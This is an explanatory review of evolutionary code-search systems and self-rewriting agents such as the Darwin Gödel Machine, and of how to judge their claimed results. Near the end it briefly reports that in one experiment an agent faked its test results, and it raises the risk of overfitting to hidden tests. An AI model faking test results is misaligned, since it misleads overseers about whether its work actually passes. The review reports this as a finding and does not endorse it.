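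#### Learning from failures in words

From a score alone, the model can tell that an edit failed, but not why. GEPA, which mainly evolves the prompts inside larger AI systems, has a language model review earlier attempts and describe what went wrong. Suppose a system prompted to read invoices often confuses the day and the month. The reviewing model might write that British invoices put the day first and add this rule to the next version of the prompt. GEPA selects parents from a Pareto set, so a prompt that does unusually well on some cases can survive even if its average score is lower.

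ShinkaEvolve uses a simpler version of the same idea. In its circle-packing run, a model summarized recent programs every ten generations and wrote recommendations for later prompts.

#### Changing the search strategy during the run

Most of these systems keep the balance between exploring and refining fixed. OpenEvolve's standard configuration explores 30% of the time. AdaEvolve adjusts the rate separately for each island, using a running measure of progress, G:

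```
G = ρ × (previous G) + (1 - ρ) × δ²
exploration rate = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + sqrt(G))
```

Here δ is the child's fractional improvement over the island's best score, or zero if it is no better, and ρ is a number below 1 that controls how quickly old progress loses weight in G. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to G.) When an island stops improving, G falls towards zero and the exploration rate rises towards 70%. An exploring island draws parents at random and prompts for something different, while a refining island favours high scorers and prompts for smaller changes.

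As printed, the formula responds weakly to ordinary gains. If every child improved on the best score by 10%, G would settle at 0.01 and the island would still explore about 65% of the time. The late gains in the circle-packing run were below 1%, which should leave the exploration rate close to 70%. Yet *AdaEvolve* describes that stage as mostly refinement.

AdaEvolve uses a bandit rule to decide which island runs next, and measures each island's gains against the best score anywhere. Suppose one island improves from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5. The second has the larger percentage gain, but its score is far below the best. Dividing both gains by 100 gives rewards of 0.10 and 0.005, so more of the budget goes to the first. If every island stalls, AdaEvolve can start a new one or ask a language model for a different approach, as it did in the circle-packing run. In tests on two problems,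 with three runs per setting, removing these suggested approaches hurt the results more than removing any of the numerical adjustments.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) evolves the search strategy itself. A strategy determines the parent program, the example programs and the type of change requested: a small refinement, a new structure or an unrestricted change. EvoX starts with random selection and uses each strategy for a window of W tests. If the best score rises by less than a set amount in that window, a language model writes a new strategy based on the earlier strategies, their results and a summary of the current population. EvoX checks that the new strategy is valid, then switches to it and keeps all existing programs.

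The system scores each strategy as

```
J = (end score - start score) × ln(1 + start score) / sqrt(W)
```

Because of the logarithm, the same improvement scores higher when the program is already good. With W = 10, a rise from 2.54 to 2.60 scores 0.024, while a rise from 1.00 to 1.06 scores 0.013. The designers fix this score, the length of the window and the threshold for a change, so EvoX rewrites its search strategy but not the rules for judging it. The agent in *Organon* (2026) can revise more of the search, including how it selects parents, prepares the workers that write new programs, evaluates candidates internally and decides which survive.

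### Agents that run their own experiments

In the systems above, the language model usually writes each edit in a single reply and can't run any code first. AgenticEvolve instead gives each island a *persistent agent*, which keeps its conversation and notes throughout the run. The agent can write and run its own test scripts, up to ten times, before it submits a program to the evaluator. It also decides which stored program to build on.

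Peng and colleagues tested this on online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the program must immediately choose a bin for each. The bins hold 150 units and the items range from 20 to 100. The first program used Best Fit, which picks the fullest bin that still has room for the item. One agent generated 400 practice sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given the room left in it now.

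Suppose an item of size 40 could go into a bin with 50 units left or one with 100. Best Fit puts it in the first, leaving a useless gap of 10. The agent estimated that a typical bin with more than 20 units left would end up with about 9 units wasted. Putting the item in the first bin would raise that bin's expected waste from 9 to 10, while putting it in the second would leave the expected waste there at about 9, so the new rule puts it in the second. The agent submitted this rule after ten experiments. On the evaluator's hidden sequences, it reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.6% to 5.4%.

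To measure the value of the experiments, Peng and colleagues ran the same system without them, five times with each of three language models. On bin packing, the average final excess was 3.4% to 4.5% with experiments and 5.5% to 6.3% without. A run cost $1.08 to $4.48 with experiments and $0.34 to $0.56 without. At equal spending, experiments still helped on bin packing, but on a factory scheduling task the version without them led early on because it could make cheap improvements immediately. Those runs ended after 90 submissions, so nobody knows whether more submissions, at the same total cost as the runs with experiments, would have closed the gap.

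Experiments can also replace many formal tests. In another task, the agents had to recover an equation for population growth that included a regular cycle. The evaluator's fitting routine kept settling on the wrong frequency. With experiments, the agents scanned many frequencies on the training data, and every island had the exact equation by its second submission. Without experiments, one island began guessing frequencies at its 54th submission and found the right one at its 107th. The study ran each version only once and used only small, inexpensive models. A stronger model might need the experiments less or design better ones.

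### Training the model during the search

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also update the language model's weights while they work on a problem. Liu and colleagues describe both as using reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In outline, the model writes a batch of programs, the evaluator scores them, and training adjusts the weights before the next batch. Later edits therefore draw on what the model has learned, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

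This addresses a limit of prompts, which have room for only a few of the programs in a large archive. It requires access to the model's weights and hardware for training, so users who can only send requests to a company's model normally can't do it. Training could also reduce diversity, because different islands may start to receive similar suggestions if the model learns to repeat the type of edit that has worked best so far. A search needs one excellent program, so a model that usually fails but occasionally makes a breakthrough can be more useful than one that reliably writes average programs, even though training for the highest average score would favour the reliable one.

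### Practical choices

**Population size.** The archive's size should suit the length of the run. Lange and colleagues stored 40 programs for a circle-packing run of 150 generations. Peng and colleagues reduced OpenEvolve's limit from 1,000 to 50, because their runs produced only 180 programs and would never have filled the larger archive. An archive that never fills doesn't discard anything, so the search relies entirely on the parent-selection rule to avoid weak programs.

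**Model mix.** The price per token (a token is a fragment of a word) can be misleading, so a short trial on the actual task is a better guide to cost. In the bin packing and scheduling tests, OpenEvolve with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per edit, mostly reasoning. At $0.60 per million output tokens, that is about 1 to 1.6 cents an edit. A full run cost $1.84 on one task and $3.06 on the other. AgenticEvolve cost less with the same model because its agent could run code and needed only about 1,000 tokens per reply. With the other two models, OpenEvolve wrote shorter replies and was the cheaper system.

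**Parallel runs.** Testing many programs at once saves time, but each edit begins without the results of the others. Splitting each test across the extra machines is often better. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test each new program, and one of its matrix multiplication programs took 15 successive mutations. On a single machine, 15 tests of that length would take about two months. If each test can be divided evenly between 100 machines, all 15 would take 15 hours.

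Independent runs are useful because luck has a large effect on any one search. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a good approach, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three runs will find one. Multiple runs also show how much the results vary, which one long run can't.

**Evaluation time.** When a test takes a fraction of a second, generating the model's edits uses most of the resources, so there is little reason to filter them before testing. When a test takes hours, it helps to remove duplicates, run a quick trial first and use more compute on each edit. Peng and colleagues cite a study of the coding-agent system Vesper, which found that with a fixed number of tokens, more reasoning on fewer programs worked better than writing more programs. That comparison doesn't count the resources used by the tests. Including them would strengthen the case for fewer programs if the tests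 were slow.

**When to stop.** A pause in progress is weak evidence that a search has finished. The circle-packing run in *AdaEvolve* stalled for eight iterations before its jump to 2.6095, and it was still improving at iteration 65. GEPA's best circle packing with GPT-5 scored 2.628 after 100 iterations, and a longer run of 150 model calls reached 2.636. A sensible rule is to set a maximum budget and a waiting period, such as 30 tests without a meaningful gain, and to try a different approach once before giving up. The user should also decide in advance how small a gain justifies continuing, since an improvement in the sixth decimal place may matter for a mathematical record but won't for a delivery route.

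## Judging a result: what the searches found and what evolution contributed

Evolutionary coding agents have beaten published results in mathematics and sped up software that specialists had already tuned. Each result depends on the language model, the prompt, the evaluator, the computing budget and the search. We can't tell from the result alone how much the search contributed, because the same model might have written an equally good program if someone had asked it many times and kept the best answer.

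### Discoveries in mathematics

FunSearch produced the first widely known result in 2023, on the cap set problem. The task is to find the largest set of points, with coordinates that are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. (Lines wrap around, so 0 follows 2.) With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points. The largest previously known cap set had 496 points, and a program that FunSearch evolved built one with 512. A computer can check this almost instantly. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point isn't in the set. The check doesn't show that 512 is the maximum. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, puts the cost of one FunSearch search on a related problem at $800 to $1,400, for two million programs.

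AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. They report that AlphaEvolve improved 14 matrix-multiplication methods in all.

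The new method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using 48 multiplications, where Strassen's uses 49. That saves 2%, but the saving grows when the method is nested. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix allows five levels of 4-by-4 blocks, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This count ignores additions and the time a computer spends moving data. Anyone can verify the method by expanding the 48 products and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication.

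The choice of baseline matters here. If the entries are ordinary numbers, an identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also needs only 48 multiplications:

```
a1*b1 + a2*b2 + a3*b3 + a4*b4
    = (a1 + b2)*(a2 + b1) + (a3 + b4)*(a4 + b3)
      - a1*a2 - a3*a4 - b1*b2 - b3*b4
```

Each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two new products, for a total of 32. The products a1·a2 and a3·a4 depend only on the row, and b1·b2 and b3·b4 only on the column, so the four rows and four columns add 16 more, bringing the total to 48. But the identity assumes that a2·b2 equals b2·a2, which is false when the entries are themselves matrices, so the method can't be applied recursively. Among methods that can be applied recursively, AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications beat Strassen's 49. The forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* points out that the new method uses complex multiplications even when the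 matrices are real. A complex multiplication takes three or four real ones, so the lower count doesn't guarantee a faster program for real matrices.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, which gives a better idea of typical results than one famous success. It matched the best known solution on most, improved on it in several, and fell short on others. The researchers say that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They consider it more important that one system handled dozens of problems without a specialist for each.

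Some of the constructions led to provable mathematical results. One problem asks for a small set in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for it. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. Two other constructions inspired papers by Terence Tao, who co-wrote the study. AlphaEvolve did worse on problems that lacked a smooth score to optimize.

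### Encryption, chips and software

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, but it is extremely slow. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes an attempt to speed it up on Google's TPUs, chips designed for machine learning. AlphaEvolve started with programs from two expert-written libraries, Jaxite and CROSS. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team also published a list of results from across Google and its customers.

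| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing an encrypted value so that calculation can continue | 10 ms | 4 ms |
| Rotating an encrypted list | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms |
| Multiplying two encrypted lists | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms |
| Share of electricity-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution | 14% | over 88% |
| Data written per storage request in Google's Spanner database | not given | 20% lower |
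| Storage space taken up by compiled software | not given | nearly 9% smaller |
| Delivery routes at the company FM Logistic | not given | 10.4% more efficient |

Most of the first gain came from three edits. Unrolling a loop let several steps share the same parameters, which cut the time from 10 to 7.8 milliseconds. Splitting a large array in two let the chip load one part while it worked on the other, reducing it to 6.3 milliseconds. The third edit nearly halved the remaining time by removing a conversion to 8-bit numbers, which was unnecessary because the existing format could hold every value from 0 to 255.

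The evidence for the encryption results is fairly good. The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran each new program on them, decrypted the answers and compared them with the correct ones. For the two list operations, it used a hidden set of inputs with known outputs. A programmer also reviews the winning code before it enters the library. These checks don't prove that the old and new code always agree, and the paper calls proving this an unsolved research problem. The search ran on 100 chips for up to a day. Its prompts included a pool of possible optimization strategies, so the engineers who wrote them deserve part of the credit.

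There is much less evidence for the other results. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says that a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed went into the company's next generation of TPUs, and the announcement says that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a memory cache, work that had previously taken people months. The announcement quotes satisfied customers but doesn't give the number of runs, any outside measurements, or the time people spent preparing the evaluators. That preparation time should be counted in any comparison with months of human work.

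### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest alternative to evolution is to send the same prompt many times and keep the best program. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts include at least one success is

```
1 - 0.99^100 = 1 - 0.366 = 63%
```

Solving a problem in an evolutionary run of 100 rounds is therefore weak evidence that evolution helped. When results are graded by score, the best of several attempts also beats the average attempt, even without evolution. In Smith's experiments on a biology task, single attempts scored 0.764 on average, while the best of 15 scored about 0.846.

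A second baseline is simple refinement, where the model sees its last attempt and the result, then tries again. If an archive, islands and parent selection do no better than this, they aren't worth the added complexity. A third baseline is to take one decent program and let an ordinary optimizer adjust its numerical parameters.

All of these need the same budget as the evolutionary search, and the result can depend on whether that budget is measured in formal tests or dollars. Peng and colleagues compared OpenEvolve with AgenticEvolve, whose agents run their own experiments between formal tests. In five of six combinations of task and model, AgenticEvolve reached OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 formal tests, while OpenEvolve ran for 180 iterations. When the budget was measured in dollars, AgenticEvolve was still ahead with two of the three models, but with GLM-5.3-Flash the two systems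 were about level on bin packing.

One run of each method isn't enough to compare them. Two identical methods that each succeed 63% of the time will give different outcomes in 46% of single-run comparisons. With five runs on each side, as Peng and colleagues had, every run of one method would beat every run of the other by chance in 2 of 252 orderings, or 0.8% of the time. Partial wins are much harder to tell from luck, and three of the study's twelve comparisons did not reach statistical significance.

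The winning program should also be tested on problems that the search didn't use. On 20 standard bin-packing problems held back from the search, AgenticEvolve's programs used an average of 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than the theoretical minimum, depending on the model. OpenEvolve's programs used 5.0% to 5.5% more, a rule from FunSearch used 5.3% more, and the simple Best Fit rule used 5.8% more. AgenticEvolve therefore kept its lead on new problems, while OpenEvolve barely improved on Best Fit.

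Even a careful comparison may not show what evolution contributed. AgenticEvolve without its experiments kept the archive and the islands, so comparing it with the full version measures the value of the experiments, not of evolution. CodeEvolve reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems, but both are evolutionary systems. A comparison with simple baselines is more relevant. According to Pelleriti and colleagues, Gideoni and colleagues showed that such baselines can match elaborate evolutionary pipelines. That is a reason to demand these baselines, though it doesn't establish that they would match evolution on every task.

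### What happens inside a run

Pelleriti and colleagues studied the search process as well as its final score. Their dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve on six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Five language models wrote the edits, and each run lasted 100 iterations. The runs produced 10,672 different programs. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can rerun a stored program or prompt with one thing changed.

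The median lineage from the first program to the best one was six edits long on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, so most of the roughly 100 programs in a typical run were not ancestors of the best one. They may still have been useful, because a search has to try things that fail, and a program outside the winning lineage can serve as an example in a prompt.

A language model labelled the edits by type. Adjusting numbers was the most common type, but not the most likely to raise the score. Compared with other edits, the odds of improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm, 1.61 times as high for those that made the code more efficient, and 3.58 times as high for those that added or removed an outside library. For example, if other edits improved the score 20% of the time, these types would improve it about 28%, 29% and 47%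 of the time.

The figure for libraries is the least reliable because it comes from only 104 edits, and this was the only category where the model's labels failed a comparison with a human's. The ratios measure how often edits helped, not by how much. About two thirds of the edits had more than one label. Number changes were 1.32 times as common among the edits that set a new best score as among all edits, so it would be wrong to dismiss tuning as useless.

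#### Restoring deleted code

In the median run, about 30% of the lines added to programs were lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations. In one run, a setting called `cooling_rate` changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back within a few iterations, and later repeated the cycle. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

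The 30% figure probably overstates how much deleted code was restored exactly. The main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the total also includes lines with the same form but different numbers, and changes to comments and spacing. Some of the rise over time is also expected, because the stock of deleted lines can only grow, which gives each new line more chances to match one. And restoring a line is the right correction when the change that removed it made the program worse. The study didn't test whether a search that kept a record of its deletions would get better results.

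#### Replaying a breakthrough

To test whether important steps were due to luck, Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 of them and sent each original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, almost never matched the original text, and reached a median of 0.76 of the original score. The researchers conclude that the prompt can broadly reproduce the gain, though the exact program varies.

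The 0.76 is weak support for that conclusion because it is a share of the total score, not of the improvement. In the circle-packing example, an edit might raise the score from 2.54 to 2.60. A replay that reached 0.76 of 2.60 would score 1.98, which is worse than the parent program. Some replays did much better, and one circle-packing step recovered almost its full score. On a mathematical inequality, the replays reached 0.96 of the score, but the study classes them as a return to the parent. The share of replays that beat the parent program would be a more useful measure.

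#### Tuning instead of evolving

Pelleriti and colleagues also asked how much of a run's gain an ordinary optimizer could achieve. They describe a program as a structure s with a list of adjustable numbers θ. Tuning keeps s fixed and looks for the best θ:

```
tuned score = highest score of s(θ) found by changing only θ
tuning gap  = best score of the whole run - tuned score
```

A large positive gap means later changes to the structure mattered. A gap of zero or less means tuning an earlier program would have done as well.

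One study tested 36 programs taken from the middle of evolutionary runs. A language model picked up to eight numbers to adjust in each program, such as step sizes and cooling rates. Bayesian optimization then tried eight random settings, followed by 16 more, each chosen using the earlier results. This tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. On 13 of 15 programs, the tuned version matched or beat the best score of the entire run. The largest gain was on a problem about placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The evolutionary run finished at 0.521, while tuning one of its earlier programs reached 0.886.

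This is good evidence that language models adjust numbers inefficiently, and using an optimizer instead takes little compute. It doesn't show that tuning can replace evolution, because evolution produced the programs that the optimizer tuned. The comparison with the final best score covers only 15 of the 36 programs. Some of the adjustable numbers controlled how many times a program restarted or how long it searched, so part of the gain may have come from using more of the allowed computing time rather than from better settings.

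#### Scores that don't carry over

The contest problems have a public test, which guided the search, and a private test used for the official ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 results on the private test.

| Framework | Results rescored | Private score rose | Private score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

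In the other 12 cases the private score didn't change. The paper says that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning the public score rose while the private one fell. But by its own counts, three frameworks exceeded 30%: EvoX at 38%, and OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve at 33% each.

Each framework has only six to nine results, so one more failure would change its percentage a lot, and the percentages can't be used to rank the frameworks. The falls also range from 1 to 1,995 rating points, and only three exceed 200. On the same contest problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 points on the private test, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

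### Testing a more scientific search

Evolutionary systems don't have to explain why a change should work, but Smith, an independent researcher, built an agent that had to. Before each edit, it wrote a hypothesis and predicted the score, and after the test it explained any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stopped, a second agent suggested a new way to think about the problem, sometimes using an idea from an unrelated field.

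The task was to write a program that finds short DNA patterns that proteins attach to. The score measures how well a pattern separates real binding sites from other DNA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent's program averaged 0.842 on 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster. The search had received feedback on 15 of these datasets, but leaving them out didn't reduce the advantage. By the usual standards, this was a successful discovery.

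Smith then tested whether the scientific procedure had caused the success. He ran ten versions of the loop, most with some part removed, about ten times each, and each run tested 15 programs. He also collected 202 independent single attempts from the same model, GLM-4.7, under two prompts. On the score that guided the search, the expected best of 15 single attempts was about 0.846. The full scientific procedure averaged 0.794 and used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with 15 million for the 15 single attempts. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat single attempts made with the simpler prompt. The agent's predictions weren't much use either, since the actual score fell inside its predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version.

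The simple refinement baseline was the best loop and had the shortest prompt, with only the problem, the testing rules, a baseline and the last attempt. It averaged 0.890, well above independent sampling. This suggests that building on earlier work improved results, while the additional procedure in other loops made them worse.

That advantage disappeared on a held-out benchmark of 53 real datasets. Smith also ran three evolutionary frameworks on the task:

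| Method | Best held-out score |
|---|---|
| CodeEvolve with extra text to reframe the problem | 0.882 |
| Full scientific procedure | 0.877 |
| Best single attempt | 0.876 |
| Simple refinement | 0.874 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.862 |
| CodeEvolve | 0.862 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.856 |

The top score came from one run, and Smith reports that no result above the best single attempt was repeatable. The comparison is also flawed because each entry in the table is the best of several programs as scored on the held-out benchmark itself, and the methods had different numbers of chances, with 197 single attempts but only 36 programs from all the evolutionary runs. The table also doesn't equalize the number of tests in each search. OpenEvolve reached its best program after about 1,000 tests.

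Someone using these systems would have to choose a program by its training score, and could end up with one that performs poorly on other data. In one run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept improving its training score. Independent sampling had the same problem under one of the two prompts. The attempt with the highest training score did poorly on real data, so drawing more attempts and keeping the top scorer made the result worse on average. Choosing better programs requires a better evaluator, whichever search method produces the candidates.

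Smith concludes that language-model agents mainly recombine what they learned in training and don't reason beyond it, but one task and one model can't support such a general claim. Smith had also preregistered a prediction that removing parts of the procedure would not improve it. The improvement was therefore an unplanned finding, though the gap between the full procedure and the shortest prompt is too large to attribute easily to chance.

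### When evolution helps

The case for evolution is strongest when a solution needs several steps and each one improves the score. Suppose a program needs two changes, and each edit has a 1% chance of making the next one. An independent attempt has to make both at once, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so at least one of 200 attempts succeeds only about 2% of the time. A search that stores the first improvement and builds on it will make both changes within 200 edits about 60% of the time. This advantage disappears if the first change doesn't raise the score, because the search then has no basis for keeping it, or if the model can write the whole solution in one reply.

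The encryption result fits this pattern well. Each of its three main edits made the program faster, and an engineer could measure each gain separately. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program took 15 successive mutations, an even longer chain. In principle, a simple loop that kept every improvement might have found the same steps in both examples without a complicated population. Islands and archives become useful when a promising program scores worse at first, as an irregular circle packing can.

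Georgiev and colleagues give another reason to build on earlier results. Most of their search programs started from the best object found so far. Programs that searched broadly did well early on, while those that made fine adjustments did well later. The final object came from a chain of these specialized methods, and perhaps none of them could have reached it alone from the original starting point. An attempt that didn't build on earlier results would have to include the whole chain.

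They also found that a more capable model needed about half as many calls as a cheap one on an easy inequality. However, runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones, which they attribute to the variety a weaker model adds. This supports mixing models, which can also be done with independent sampling.

Peng and colleagues' work on recovering scientific equations gives some indirect support for keeping several lines of search, or islands. AgenticEvolve, with three islands, recovered the correct structure of 11 of 12 equations, some with negligible extra terms. SR-Scientist, a single agent that could also analyse the data, recovered six at almost the same total cost, about $6.60. AgenticEvolve without experiments also recovered six, and PySR, a traditional genetic-programming system, recovered one. The islands may have helped AgenticEvolve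 outperform the single agent, but the two systems differ in other ways, and each ran only once per equation. Peng and colleagues say that how much evolutionary structure such agents need is still an open question.

In the contest results, the benefit depended strongly on the task. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's program gained 2,194 rating points on the private test, while the other three frameworks gained nothing. On another, OpenEvolve gained 1,735 points, ShinkaEvolve gained ten and the others gained none. These programs did improve on unseen tests, but each framework had only one result per problem, so the gains could as easily reflect a lucky run as a better search.

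### A checklist for a claimed discovery

1. *Is the baseline the best earlier result under the same rules?* Winograd's identity equals AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications if the method only has to work for ordinary numbers.
2. *Who can check the result?* Anyone can verify a cap set or a multiplication method. A company's internal speed-up depends on the company's own measurements.
3. *What did people contribute?* The starting program, hints in the prompt and repairs to the evaluator can matter more than the search.
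4. *How well do independent attempts do with the same model, prompt and total budget?* The budget should include the cost of testing, experiments and abandoned runs.
5. *Would simple refinement or 24 tests of parameter tuning have been enough?* The second of these is cheap to try on almost any program with adjustable numbers.
6. *How many runs were there, and does the claim use the average or the best?* One success is enough for a mathematical record, but not for a claim that one search method is better than another.
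7. *Does the gain survive a held-out test that played no part in choosing the winner?* The highest of several hundred held-out scores doesn't meet this condition.
8. *Is the gain larger than the evaluator's error, and large enough to matter?* A tolerance of 0.001 in a circle-packing test can create a bigger gain than the difference between recent records.

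## Letting an agent rewrite its own code

A self-rewriting agent applies the search to its own scaffold. The results are harder to evaluate than a circle packing, which only has to be good once, because an edit to the agent affects its later tasks and sometimes its later edits. The Gödel machine, the theoretical model behind much of this work, deals with this by changing its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

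### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts: a problem solver, which might control a robot, and a proof searcher. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, its own code, the rewards, and whatever its designers know about the environment. Its goal is to maximize *utility*, which is normally the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

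```
u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T) ]
```

Here t is the current time step, r(t) is the reward at that step, T is the last step, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. It runs a rewrite only when it has proved that

```
u(run the rewrite now)  >  u(keep the current code and continue searching)
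```

This condition is stricter than requiring the rewrite to be an improvement. Suppose the current code would earn a total reward of 100 if left unchanged, and a rewrite would raise this to 105. If another hour of searching would probably turn up a rewrite with a net total of 112, then keeping the current code and continuing to search is worth 112, so the machine rejects the rewrite worth 105. Any rewrite that passes is therefore the best available choice, given the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial method of searching for proofs. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

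Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it can't prove. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements even with unlimited computing power, and with limited power it must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, humans can't do much either. But programmers routinely improve software by testing changes, without proving that they help.

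Nearly every useful change to an agent built around a language model is impossible to prove useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool that runs tests. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though it seems certain to help a coding agent. A proof would have to cover how the model responds to the tool's output on all the tasks it is likely to meet. Nobody knows how to derive that from the model's billions of weights, or how to write axioms for the tasks users will bring.

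Testing the new version is practical, but its results are less certain than a proof. If an agent solves 40% of tasks in the long run, its score on a sample of 60 tasks will vary with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so luck could easily produce a 5-point gain. A test also measures only the agent's current performance, whereas the utility used in the proof covers its whole future, including later rewrites. And a test doesn't show whether making a change is better than searching further, so a system that accepts every improvement can get stuck with a design that no single edit will improve.

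### Programs that improve improvers

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early system that uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with an *improver*, a program that takes a piece of code, a function for scoring it and a language model, and returns a better piece of code. A simple improver might ask the model for five rewrites and return the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, STOP can run it on its own text:

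```
new improver = old improver(meta-utility, old improver's code, language model)
```

The *meta-utility* scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to other tasks. If one improver raises the average score on those tasks from 0.50 to 0.60 and another to 0.65, the second has the higher meta-utility. The language model stays the same in every round. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the strategies STOP discovered included genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a method that accepts some worse solutions early in a search and fewer later.

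This design assumes that a program that is good at improving ordinary solutions will also be good at improving programs like itself. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* offers this as an intuition, and later systems make the same assumption. In STOP's experiments, the model made substantial improvements less often when it was given an English description of the scoring function instead of its code.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) uses a *meta-agent*, an agent that writes other agents. For each agent, it has to write only one function, which takes a task and returns an answer, and it has ready-made code for jobs such as calling the language model. In each round, the meta-agent reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new idea and writes the code. It checks twice that the design is new, and then the system tests the agent on validation data. If the code produces errors, the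 meta-agent can try to repair it up to five times. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* reports that this method outperformed the best human-designed agents on several comprehension and reasoning tasks.

The meta-agent never changes, so by the hundredth round it has more examples to read but is no better at designing agents. The Self-Improving Coding Agent removes the separation between the meta-agent and the agents it designs by having the best version so far edit the shared code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one part of that agent studies the archive and proposes a change, and another part writes it. Because the search always builds on the best version, it can get stuck.

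### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a single agent that solves coding tasks and edits its own code, but any working version in its archive can become a parent. The first agent was deliberately simple. It had a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one that ran terminal commands and one that displayed or overwrote whole files.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks as evaluators. SWE-bench Verified contains real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its changes to the project's code pass a set of hidden tests. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages. The agents used o3-mini as the frozen model for solving the Polyglot exercises, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote their edits to themselves.

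Each new agent comes from the same sequence of steps:

1. The system selects a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the agent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the agent's solution, the hidden tests and their results.
3. The o1 model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request, like those that programmers receive from users.
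4. The parent treats the request as an ordinary coding task and edits a copy of its own code.
5. The system tests the child. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, whatever its score.

The instructions for the diagnosis contain a lot of human advice. They tell the model to suggest tools that work on any project, to avoid loops that might never end, and not to force the agent to use a particular tool.

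Showing the hidden tests to the diagnosing model is risky because the model could propose code that works only on those tests. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits and found no sign of this, although in a separate experiment an agent did fake its test results. Agents that evolved on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, a gain that memorized SWE-bench answers could not explain.

#### Staged tests

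A child first attempts ten tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a working child then attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a child must solve over 40% of the first ten tasks to move on to a set of 50.

The early test saves a lot of money, because about half of the 80 children in the SWE-bench run could no longer edit code. Running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so giving all 80 agents the longer test would have cost about $28,000. The whole run, including the larger tests for the best agents, cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. Running 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $5.

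#### Choosing a parent by score and number of children

The selection rule weights agents as the ShinkaEvolve rule does, but compares each score with a fixed midpoint of 50% instead of the median:

```
w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(-10(s_i - 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + n_i)
```

Here s_i is the fraction of tasks that agent i solves, and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. Broken children don't count against their parent. The rule excludes only agents with a perfect score.

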